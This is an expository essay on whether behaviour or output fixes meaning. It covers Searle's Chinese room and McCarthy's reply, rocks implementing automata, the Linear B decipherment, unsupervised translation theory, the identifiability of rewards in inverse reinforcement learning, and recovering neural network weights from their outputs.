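In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The people outside think that someone in the room understands the language. Searle concluded that running the right program does not by itself make a computer understand language, because syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

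In *Scientific American* in January 1990, Searle added that the man in the Chinese room, out of boredom, could decide to interpret the symbols as moves in a chess game, and that a woman looking through the window could interpret them as stock-market predictions. He saw no limit to the number of such interpretations.

In several drafts of a letter to the magazine's editor, McCarthy called this claim testable and false. Suppose someone reads a Chinese sentence as a stock-market prediction and takes the character for "dog" to mean IBM. With some ingenuity, they can make the other characters in the sentence fit. But the character for "dog" must still mean IBM when it appears again, and the first sentence has already fixed the meanings of some of the characters now around it. McCarthy argues that the interpretation very soon fails. Changing the meanings of a few rare words, as in the altered dictionary,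 would not produce a chosen interpretation of the whole text. McCarthy (1990) challenged anyone to turn a full page of conversation from a Chinese novel into a stock-market prediction in this way.

We can estimate how quickly the chess interpretation would fail. Suppose each character stands for a move from one square of the board to another. There are $64 \times 63 = 4{,}032$ such moves, of which perhaps 30 are legal in a typical position. When a new character appears, the interpreter can choose any of the 30, which gives 4.9 bits of freedom. When a character reappears, its move is already fixed and has only about a 1 in 134 chance of being legal, which removes 7.1 bits.

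If 75 of the first 100 characters are new, the interpreter gains about 370 bits of freedom and loses about 180, so there are many chess interpretations. If 250 of the first 500 are new, the gain is about 1,230 bits and the loss about 1,770. The expected number of chess interpretations is then about $2^{-540}$, even if we accept games that no sensible player would play. This fits McCarthy's guess that a few hundred characters of Chinese would exclude a second solution.

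An interpreter could avoid the problem by letting "dog" mean IBM in one sentence and something else in the next. McCarthy's answer is based on description length. There is a language in which the conversation is a stock-market prediction, but he says its rules will almost certainly be as long as the text itself. The conversation contains no information about the stock market, so the entire prediction has to come from the rules. In an earlier note on Searle, McCarthy (1986) imagined assigning English words in alphabetical order to Chinese characters in dictionary order. The resulting dialogue would follow no rules that anyone could state briefly. He added that a correct solution, by contrast, "decodes additional material".

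Real Chinese has long rules too, so comparing the lengths of the rules works only for long texts. Suppose a dictionary and grammar of Chinese take a million bits, and the rules that force the stock-market interpretation take 5 bits for each character of the conversation. For a page of 500 characters, the stock-market rules take only 2,500 bits, so choosing the shorter rules would favour that interpretation. But those rules grow with the conversation, while the dictionary and grammar stay the same size. Beyond 200,000 characters, about the length of a novel, the stock-market rules are longer. McCarthy guessed that a linguist with a whole Chinese novel and no other information could work out most of the words in a year or two.

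McCarthy's reply defeats Searle's examples if the text is long and the interpreter must use fixed or reasonably short rules, but it does not defeat the conclusion Searle wanted to draw from them. A long cryptogram has only one solution, yet the paper it is written on does not understand the message. Likewise, the symbols in the room could have only one sensible interpretation without the room understanding any of them. McCarthy treats this as a separate matter. He says that if only one ascription of beliefs and goals fits the system, we can choose whether to call them its real beliefs, though we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to one another.

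The reply also doesn't answer the permutation argument. The permuted interpretation gives each word the same meaning every time, so repetition in the text can't rule it out. Its rules are longer than the usual ones because they have to include the permutation, but they don't grow with the text. For 100 objects, the permutation adds at most 525 bits.

McCarthy's example of a child learning to speak shows where he and Quine differ. A mother points at a cat and says "kitty", which the child could take to mean "finger". That reading becomes less likely when she points at a dog and says "doggie". More evidence helps here because a finger can be present without a cat, whereas Quine chose rabbits and undetached rabbit parts because they are always present together.

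The reply has some force against Quine's claim about whole sentences, but it is not decisive. Quine accepted that a translator should avoid making the foreign grammar too complicated, since the speakers had to be able to learn it. A rival translation that needs a new exception for every new sentence would therefore fail by his standards as well as McCarthy's. But some rival might have short rules and still give quite different sentences. Bostrom thinks neither side has a good argument about this, though he suspects the indeterminacy is small.

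### A rock that runs every program

Searle also applied his argument to computers. He claimed that some pattern of molecule movements in a wall has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall could be interpreted as running it. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim, that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If so, finding an automaton in a brain or a computer would reveal nothing about that brain or computer.

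Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how the proof works. The example compares an automaton without inputs, which alternates between states A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can therefore label all its conditions in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and all the rest B. With these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

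Chalmers objects that this matches only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B reliably, even if the weather had been different, and it would also have to have states corresponding to any that the automaton has but did not enter. He then shows that any system with a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, can meet this objection. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

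Inputs make the requirement much stricter, because the mapping must also hold for inputs that did not occur. Suppose we match a rock to the three-state box while someone presses the button once a minute. We can label the rock's successive conditions 0, 1, 2, 0 and so on. But if the person had skipped a press, the box would have stayed in the same state, while the rock would still have moved on to the next label. The rock therefore does not implement the box. Other critics of Searle make the same point about his wall.

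Even this is not strict enough to identify what goes on inside a machine. Chalmers compares an automaton that always outputs zero with one that works out whether each input is prime but still outputs zero. If we add a dial and a memory that records all inputs to the simple machine, we can map its states to those of the prime-tester for every possible input. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, so he requires the states to have parts. Each part of the automaton must correspond to a separate region of the machine, and each region must change according to the rules for that part. This excludes far more accidental matches, but checking it requires access to the machine's internals.

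In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the record of a single run. Chalmers could accept that the record matches, since he objects that a record is not enough. Chalmers seems right if the goal is to interpret a machine. The rock's labels come from a list of times that must grow with every extra minute, like the rules of the invented stock-market language, and the list cannot be used to predict what the rock would have done if anything had been different.

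The same test applies to Searle's room. A transcript records one run of a conversation, but the rule book would also have produced answers to questions nobody asked. Anyone who says the room is playing chess needs an interpretation that makes all those answers legal moves too.

### Linear B and Linear A

McCarthy cites the decipherment of ancient inscriptions as evidence that a natural language does not allow many interpretations. The best-known case is Linear B, a script found on clay tablets made in Crete and mainland Greece before 1200 BC. It has about 90 signs for syllables, along with numerals and small pictures of goods. Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 without any bilingual text.

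Ventris built on the work of the American scholar Alice Kober, who had noticed groups of words that shared a beginning but had different endings, as the forms of a noun do in Latin. Where the ending changed, the last signs probably had the same consonant and different vowels. Ventris arranged the signs in a grid of shared consonants and vowels before he knew how any of them sounded. He then guessed that some words found only on the Cretan tablets were the names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos and its harbour Amnisos. A few such guesses gave sounds to much of the grid, and other words began to look like Greek. Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan, so he can hardly have found Greek because he was looking for it.

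A tablet from Pylos that had played no part in the decipherment soon provided the kind of test McCarthy describes. With Ventris's values, one of its words reads *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods", beside a picture of a three-legged cauldron. Further along, words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles" stand next to pictures of matching vessels. If a wrong set of values produced each syllable at random from about 60 possibilities, it would give *ti-ri-po-de* there about once in 13 million tries.

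Some details remain open, as in the French cryptogram. A few rare signs still have no agreed value. The spelling also omits many consonants, so *pa-te* can be *pater*, "father", or *pantes*, "all", and only the context shows which.

Linear A, a Cretan script older than Linear B, has not been deciphered. The two scripts share many signs, so scholars can pronounce much of Linear A approximately. But it doesn't seem to record Greek, and nobody has established a link to any other known language. The surviving texts contain only about 7,400 signs, mostly in short lists. Still, the word *ku-ro* probably means "total", because it comes before the last number in many lists, and that number is often the sum of the others.

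Scholars have been unable to read Linear A because there is too little text and no known language to compare it with, so their failure is not evidence that it has several equally good interpretations. The decipherment of Linear B shows that the sounds of a script can be recovered when it records a language related to one that scholars already know. It doesn't count against Quine, because scholars took for granted what the Greek word for "tripod" refers to.

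### Translation without parallel texts

Computers can now translate between some pairs of languages, such as English and French, after training mainly on separate texts in each, with few or no translated examples. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when this could work for a source as unfamiliar as the calls of sperm whales. Their learner has a collection of source texts, a set of candidate translators, and a language model that estimates how plausible any English text is. It picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. They define the correct translation as the one that a hypothetical "mermaid", fluent in both English and whale communication, would give.

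Their first model of language is a food web in which each sentence states that one animal eats another. They illustrate it with these sentences.

| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | bwytaodd siarc siarc |
| salmon eat herring | bwytaodd eog bennog |
| sharks eat sharks | bwytaodd siarc eog |
| herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals) | |

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, so *eog* is "salmon", and salmon eat herring, so *bennog* is "herring". The word order is also determined, because if the eater came last, *eog* would be an animal that eats sharks but isn't a shark, and the English sentences mention no such animal.

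Real languages would match less neatly. In the model, the English web has $n$ animals, each eating $d$ others on average, and the source language has words for $r$ of them. The agreement between the two webs is $\alpha$, which is 1 if they match completely and close to 0 if they are almost unrelated. With at least 99 per cent probability, after $m$ sentences the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

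$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}.$$

The second term shrinks as the learner gets more text, but the first does not. For instance, if two animals had exactly the same predators and prey, the learner could not tell them apart from any number of sentences about eating. Such coincidences become rarer as $d$ grows, so a language that expresses more about each animal is easier to translate.

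The second model assumes nothing about grammar. It relies only on the fact that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later produce one. The reasoning resembles Hellman's count of spurious keys. Suppose a translator gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of texts wrong, and each wrong translation has a probability $\alpha$ of being nonsense. It will get through $m$ texts undetected with probability about $e^{-\alpha\varepsilon m}$. Among $|\Theta|$ candidates, we can therefore expect at most $|\Theta|e^{-\alpha\varepsilon m}$ translators this bad to survive, which falls below one when

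$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha m}.$$

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues has the same form, apart from a constant factor and a limit set by the number of different texts in the source language. They also prove that, for some sets of translators no larger than $\Theta$, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

As with a cipher, the longer the translator's description, the more text the learner needs. Suppose there are as many candidate translators as there are keys to a substitution cipher, and half of all wrong translations are nonsense. With the constants in the theorem, about 8,100 texts are enough to reduce the error to 10 per cent, as long as the source language has at least 130,000 different texts. For a translator with 5 billion numerical settings of 16 bits each, the same formula gives nearly 7 trillion texts. Bounds of this kind often greatly overstate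 how much data neural networks need, but they show why simple translators have an advantage in the theory.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages, and the results agreed with the theorems. In the food-web tests, which used up to ten animals, source languages with more words gave more accurate translations. The team did not translate any whale calls, and their bounds do not cover how long a computer would take to find the best translator. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies codes that artificial agents develop to communicate with one another. These codes are a useful test case because researchers can know what the agents were shown and compare it with the translation.

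The theory also assumes that a correct translator exists, that it is among the candidates, and that the language model never assigns zero probability to the correct translator's output. Quine would not grant these assumptions. The food-web model also fixes what "eat" means. Without that restriction, we could permute the animals and adjust the meaning of *bwytaodd* to match, and every sentence would still be true.

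Goldwasser and colleagues also worry that two beings might converse through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural. In their theory the translator would still be wrong, because the mermaid would have translated differently. If the wrong translator's translations also fitted everything either being was disposed to say and do, Quine would deny that there was any mistake.

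## Inferring the goals of an imperfect planner

To explain what a person or machine does, we usually need to know what it wants as well as what it believes. An observer can try to infer its goals from its actions, but those actions also depend on how well it pursues the goals. When a grandfather loses at chess to his six-year-old granddaughter, every move he made is consistent both with wanting to win and playing badly and with wanting her to win and playing well.

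Researchers split such an account into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, or state, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. The planner contains all the agent's skill, habits and mistakes.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an observed policy. In both, later rewards usually count for less, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now.

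### What a perfect planner leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the agent always acts optimally. Even then, many rewards fit the same policy. For example, if every action earns zero, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This heuristic rules out the zero reward, but the agent's real reward may still differ from the one chosen.

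Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for being in four places behaves the same in every environment as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets of numbers differ only in their units and starting point.

The rest of the ambiguity comes from seeing too few situations. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest route through a maze to some cheese. It may care only about the cheese, or it may also like a shiny object that lies on the route. We could move the walls so that the cheese is eleven steps away and the object four. If the mouse now goes to the object and stays there, and its discount factor is 0.8, it must like the object at least a fifth as much as the cheese, because the cheese is seven steps farther away and $0.8^{7}$ is about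 0.21.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's rewards. Suppose there are 100 places. The experimenter pairs them up, lets the agent choose within each pair, then pairs the winners and repeats until one is left. This identifies the best place in seven rounds, and a similar process identifies the worst in seven more. For each remaining place, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds seven times, for all the places at once, the experimenter can measure each reward to within one per cent of the range, using 21 experiments in total.

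Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation with mazes of 100 squares, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze was still off by more than 5, on average, on the square it misjudged most. They found it effective to choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

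These methods cannot rule out the zero reward, which fits the results no matter how many experiments are run. Amin and Singh accept this and require only that a method give the right answer for agents that care about something.

### What mistakes reveal

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. A perfect planner that prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, whether it likes tea slightly more or a hundred times more. The more a noisy planner prefers tea, the more often it takes it, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often it chooses tea.

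Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a planner of this kind. It chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking the action, including everything that follows, $V(s)$ is the value of being in the state, and $\lambda$ measures the noise. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the agent takes tea 73 per cent of the time, tea is worth about one unit more to it than coffee.

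The policy still does not determine the reward. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20 independent ones, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Cao and colleagues prove that the missing 10 numbers are the values of the states, and that we can choose them freely. For any function $v$ on the states, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

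produces exactly the observed policy, where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 moves between a hall and a kitchen. We add 9 to its reward for entering the kitchen, subtract 1 for each step it stays there and subtract 10 when it leaves. If it enters and leaves at the next step, it gains 9 and loses $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If it stays one step longer, it gains 9 and loses $0.9 + 8.1 = 9$. The changes always cancel, so the agent behaves as before, and an observer can't tell whether it enjoys entering the kitchen. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping.

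The changes do not cancel for an agent with a different discount factor. If a second agent has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, the added rewards mean that it gains 9 and loses only 5 from a brief visit to the kitchen, so it should go there more often than it would without them. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two such agents determines the reward up to a constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ enough. A small difference would be hard to use in practice. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the agent would gain only 0.1 from the visit, and detecting the effect would take far more observations.

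### When the remaining ambiguity affects a decision

An observer may not need to know the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible after unlimited evidence of various kinds.

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
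| Every action that a perfect planner would be willing to take | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The policy of a noisy planner, and how noisy it is | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to the reward for events that cannot happen |
| Exact preferences between lotteries over whole histories | Multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping that is equal at every starting state, and changes to events that the agent can never reach |

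A bet on a fair coin shows how reward can be moved between outcomes without changing behaviour. One agent gets a reward of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Another gets 5 either way because it enjoys betting. Both get 5 on average, so they bet equally often.

Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for whether such ambiguity matters. It is harmless for a decision if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same decision. Most of the sources of evidence they study pass this test for finding the best policy in the environment where the observer collected the data. For example, we can advise the two agents about the same fair coin without knowing why they bet.

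An exact ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine what someone should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we know only that someone prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to staying at home. She can have Paris for certain or toss a coin between Rome and home. She should take Paris if the three are worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, but toss the coin if they are worth 10, 1 and 0. If her choices were noisy, we could distinguish these cases, because she would mistakenly choose Paris over Rome more often if the two were worth nearly the same to her.

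The ambiguity also matters when the environment changes. If the coin always lands tails, betting is worth 0 to the first agent and still 5 to the second. If each is offered 3 not to bet, the first should accept and the second should refuse. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may give that action any expected value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do in the bet.

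This limits one of the main uses of inferring a reward. Cao and colleagues connect the problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. People change their decisions when government policy changes, so a pattern in their past behaviour may not continue. To predict what they will do under a new policy, an economist needs to know the rewards behind the pattern.

### When the planner is unknown

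So far the observer has known how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and wants to split the policy into a reward and a planner.

Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof starts with any policy and any reward, such as the grandfather's way of playing chess and a desire to lose. It then defines a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Given the desire to lose, this planner produces the grandfather's moves, as it would given any other desire.

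A rival account of an agent's behaviour can still make its choices depend on the reward, as an example with two options shows. Suppose Anna always takes tea rather than coffee. If tea has a reward of 1 for her and coffee 0, she is rational and takes the drink with the larger reward. If tea has a reward of −1 and coffee 0, she wants to avoid tea, but she could still take it if she is anti-rational and always chooses the smaller reward. With these two reward functions and two drinks, there are four possible planners in all.

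| Planner | If she wants tea | If she wants to avoid tea |
|---|---|---|
| Takes what she wants more | tea | coffee |
| Takes what she wants less | coffee | tea |
| Always takes tea | tea | tea |
| Always takes coffee | coffee | coffee |

Four of the eight combinations produce tea, two with each reward. So if we consider all the planners equally likely, Anna's choice gives us no evidence about whether she likes tea. The same holds for any finite set of rewards and policies, because each reward has the same number of planners that turn it into the observed policy. The unknown planner hides the reward in the same way that the random key of a one-time pad hides the message.

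The rival accounts make the same predictions about what Anna will do, so anyone who only wants to predict her choices can ignore the difference. But the difference matters to a helper who has to choose a drink for her, because bringing tea when she wants to avoid it is the worst possible result. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to half of the worst case, whichever drink she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions, no helper can guarantee doing better than this.

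### Why simplicity does not settle it

McCarthy rejected the stock-market reading of a Chinese novel because the rules for producing it would be as long as the text. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler accounts does not rule out strange planners when the account must cover a whole human policy, even though "takes what she wants" seems simpler than an arbitrary habit for every situation. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

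They construct three accounts that are nearly as short as possible but tell us nothing useful:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
- The agent wants, in each state, to do exactly what it does there, and takes whatever action it wants most.
- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does in each state, and takes whatever action it wants least.

Each of the three useless accounts contains the policy plus a few extra instructions. No account that fits can be much shorter, because any such account can generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 100 bits. Any account that fits must take at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise adding the instruction would produce a shorter program for the policy. If the extra instructions in the useless accounts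 also take 100 bits, those accounts take 1,000,100 bits each. The account we are looking for can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than they are.

A difference of 200 bits could still be decisive. If each extra bit makes an account half as likely, one that is 10 bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely. The argument therefore shows that the useless accounts are close to the shortest, but not that they are shorter than the right one. To reach that conclusion, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is much longer than the shortest possible one.

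Their evidence for the conjecture is mostly that human irrationality is complicated. In experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers have affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of each such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a reasonable account contains information that the policy doesn't.

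The reversed account comes from a symmetry, as with the bits of the flipping box, and does not depend on the conjecture. We can construct it from any account of a person by changing the sign of every reward and making the planner do the opposite of what it would have done with the original reward. The two changes cancel, as they did for Anna, and add only a few instructions. Simplicity gives us no clear reason to prefer the original, since a program that finds the smallest number is as short as one that finds the largest.

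The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the right account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like reversing a sign, have short programs. They also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length did not remove the problem.

### Why watching longer does not help

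Observing more behaviour never rules out a reversed account of a person, whereas more ciphertext usually rules out a wrong key. If Anna starts choosing between juice and water, the rational and anti-rational accounts can both fit whatever she picks, and they then predict the same later choices of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a complete policy for this reason, since an observer who can already predict every choice would learn nothing more by watching.

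Observing the agent in new environments doesn't help either. An anti-rational agent that wants to avoid cheese runs through every maze just like a rational one that wants it. If the mouse were anti-rational, the 21 experiments of Amin and Singh would measure its rewards to within one per cent, but with every sign reversed.

Even a slightly wrong assumption about the planner can mislead an observer. Suppose a smoker wants to stop but takes nine of every ten cigarettes people offer him. An observer who treats him as a noisy planner with $\lambda = 1$ will conclude that smoking is worth about 2.2 units more to him than refusing. Watching him respond to another 10,000 offers would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct its sign, because the observer assumes his mistakes are random when they consistently favour smoking.

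### Adding assumptions about rationality

McCarthy's own criteria would exclude some of these rivals. Economy does little to separate them, but he also asked that an agent's actions be rational given its beliefs and goals. That requirement favours the account in which Anna likes tea over the one in which she always takes what she wants less, and it counts against an account in which she wants nothing.

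The criterion can fail when an agent makes real mistakes. Even if the grandfather is just a bad player, it favours the interpretation that he wanted to lose, since his moves would then have served his goal. It also doesn't rule out the interpretation that an agent wants to do exactly what it does. McCarthy's preference for accounts that cover a whole family of machines may help with this second problem, because "wants to win, but overlooks threats from knights" could describe many players, while a list of one man's moves describes only him.

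These criteria are compatible with the theorem because they supply assumptions about how the agent plans, and the theorem only rules out inferring goals from behaviour without such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they specify what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

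A few assumptions may be enough. If we assume that Anna does not want to burn her hand, and she always pulls it away from a hot stove, we can reject the anti-rational planner for stoves. If we also assume that she plans the same way about drinks, we can infer that she likes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer goals and biases together using narrower assumptions. They allow for a few specific errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This could help with the smoker if his error is one of these.

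An agent's internal workings are another source of evidence about its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She stays in the game. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

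Even this assumes that the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. We could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. If she stays in only when her hand is better, she seems to want the money. But to conclude this we have to assume, as people normally do when they judge one another, that she is not anti-rational.

### Rewards recovered from language models

This problem matters in practice for language models. Developers often train a model with rewards based on human judgements of its answers, and it can be hard to tell what reward the model has learned. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct that reward. The paper also proposes comparing the results with psychologists' models of how people infer one another's goals, under different assumptions about how the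 agent thinks.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward from a language model trained to copy example answers. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the paper treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. It proves that, under standard assumptions, this training is equivalent to a known method of inverse reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the probability the trained model gives a token is then the reward for that token plus a potential-shaping term, like the one in the kitchen example.

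For example, suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −1. These could be the rewards for the three tokens, but so could 0, −4 and 0, with a suitable choice of potential. Both sets add up to −4, so the answer as a whole gets the same reward. But the first and last tokens are slightly bad under the first set and neutral under the second.

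Again, whether this matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between complete answers to the same question doesn't need to know which token made an answer worse. But when further training rewards the model token by token, the way reward is divided among tokens affects at least how quickly the model learns. The paper chooses a baseline for measuring each token's reward and builds a training method on the result.

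For complete answers, the recovered reward is the logarithm of the model's probability, plus a constant, so it ranks the answers exactly as the model does. This resembles the account on which an agent wants to do whatever it does. The method also assumes the examples come from an agent that plans well. If the people who wrote them regularly confused two drugs, the recovered reward would be higher for the wrong drug.

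## Recovering a neural network's weights from its outputs

There may be no fact about what someone really believes or wants, but a neural network's weights are numbers in a file, and like a cipher's key they have definite values. An observer who can only choose the network's inputs and read its outputs can ask whether those outputs determine the weights.

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), this function is $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3 turns the inputs 4 and 1 into 4, and the inputs 1 and 1 into 0. The layers before the last are called hidden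 layers. The last layer usually applies only its weights and bias, without a function such as ReLU.

### Changes that no output reveals

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's outputs. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, its output doubles, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Rescaling by any other positive factor works the same way. These changes matter no more than renaming the states of an automaton, so researchers call a network's weights identifiable if the outputs determine them up to reordering and rescaling.

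Older networks often used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Tanh units don't allow rescaling, but $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$, so we can reverse the sign of every weight and bias attached to a unit. A network with ten tanh units in one hidden layer therefore has $2^{10} \times 10!$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent sets of weights.

### Uniqueness for smooth units

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer is minimal, its function determines its weights, up to reordering and sign changes. A network is minimal if no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function. Minimality is necessary because redundant units leave some weights undetermined. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights could be anything. If two units always produce the same output, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 3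 and 4 give the same function as 5 and 2.

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to any number of layers. The outputs also determine the number of layers and units, so the observer doesn't need to know these in advance. The theorem requires that every weight and bias be nonzero and that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value. Also, the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not equal a fraction with a small denominator, where "small" depends on the width of the layer. Weights and biases picked at random from a continuous range will almost certainly meet these conditions.

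Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. The proof extends the output function to complex numbers. Their activation function, $\tanh(t/2)$, becomes infinite when $t$ is an odd multiple of $\pi i$. A first-layer unit with weight 2 and bias 1 therefore becomes infinite at points spaced $\pi$ apart on the vertical line with real part −1/2. We can calculate from the spacing that the weight is 2 or −2, and from the line's position that the bias is 1 or −1, with the same sign as the weight. In later layers, such points cluster around those of the layer before, so we can find the number of layers by counting the levels of clustering.

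The theorem assumes that the output is known exactly for every input. A finite list of rounded outputs would not determine how the function behaves at complex numbers, so the proof shows that the weights are unique without giving a practical way to find them.

### Two ReLU units

The output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces, which makes small examples easy to solve by hand. Take

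$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) - \text{ReLU}(3-x).$$

Suppose an observer has the graph of a function $f$ and knows that a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units computes it. The function equals $x-3$ up to $x=1$, $3x-5$ from there to $x=3$, and $2x-2$ after that, so its graph has slopes of 1, 3 and 2, with bends at $x=1$ and $x=3$. Each unit produces one bend, at the input where it switches on or off.

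The slope rises by 2 at the first bend and falls by 1 at the second. These changes don't determine which way each unit faces, because $2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is on to the right of 1, and $2\,\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is on to the left, both raise the slope by 2 there. But at the far left only the left-facing units are on, so the slope there depends on which units face left.

| Unit with its bend at 1 | Unit with its bend at 3 | Far-left slope if the changes are +2 and −1 | Far-left slope if the changes are +2 and −2 |
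|---|---|---|---|
| faces right | faces right | 0 | 0 |
| faces left | faces right | −2 | −2 |
| faces right | faces left | 1 | 2 |
| faces left | faces left | −1 | 0 |

The far-left slope of $f$ is 1, so the unit at 1 faces right and the unit at 3 faces left. Since $f(0) = -3$, the output bias must then be zero. The observer has recovered the network up to reordering and rescaling.

The network has seven parameters (two incoming weights, two outgoing weights, two unit biases and an output bias), and rescaling makes two of them arbitrary. The other five correspond to the positions of the two bends, the two changes of slope and the height of the graph. The far-left slope is a sixth measurement, which provides a check, as redundancy does in a cipher. If it had been 5, no network with two units would have fitted, and the observer would have known the class of candidates was too narrow.

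The last column of the table shows how uniqueness can fail. If the changes of slope are +2 and −2, the far-left slope is 0 whether both units face right or both face left, and indeed

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-3) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(1-x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(3-x) + 4.$$

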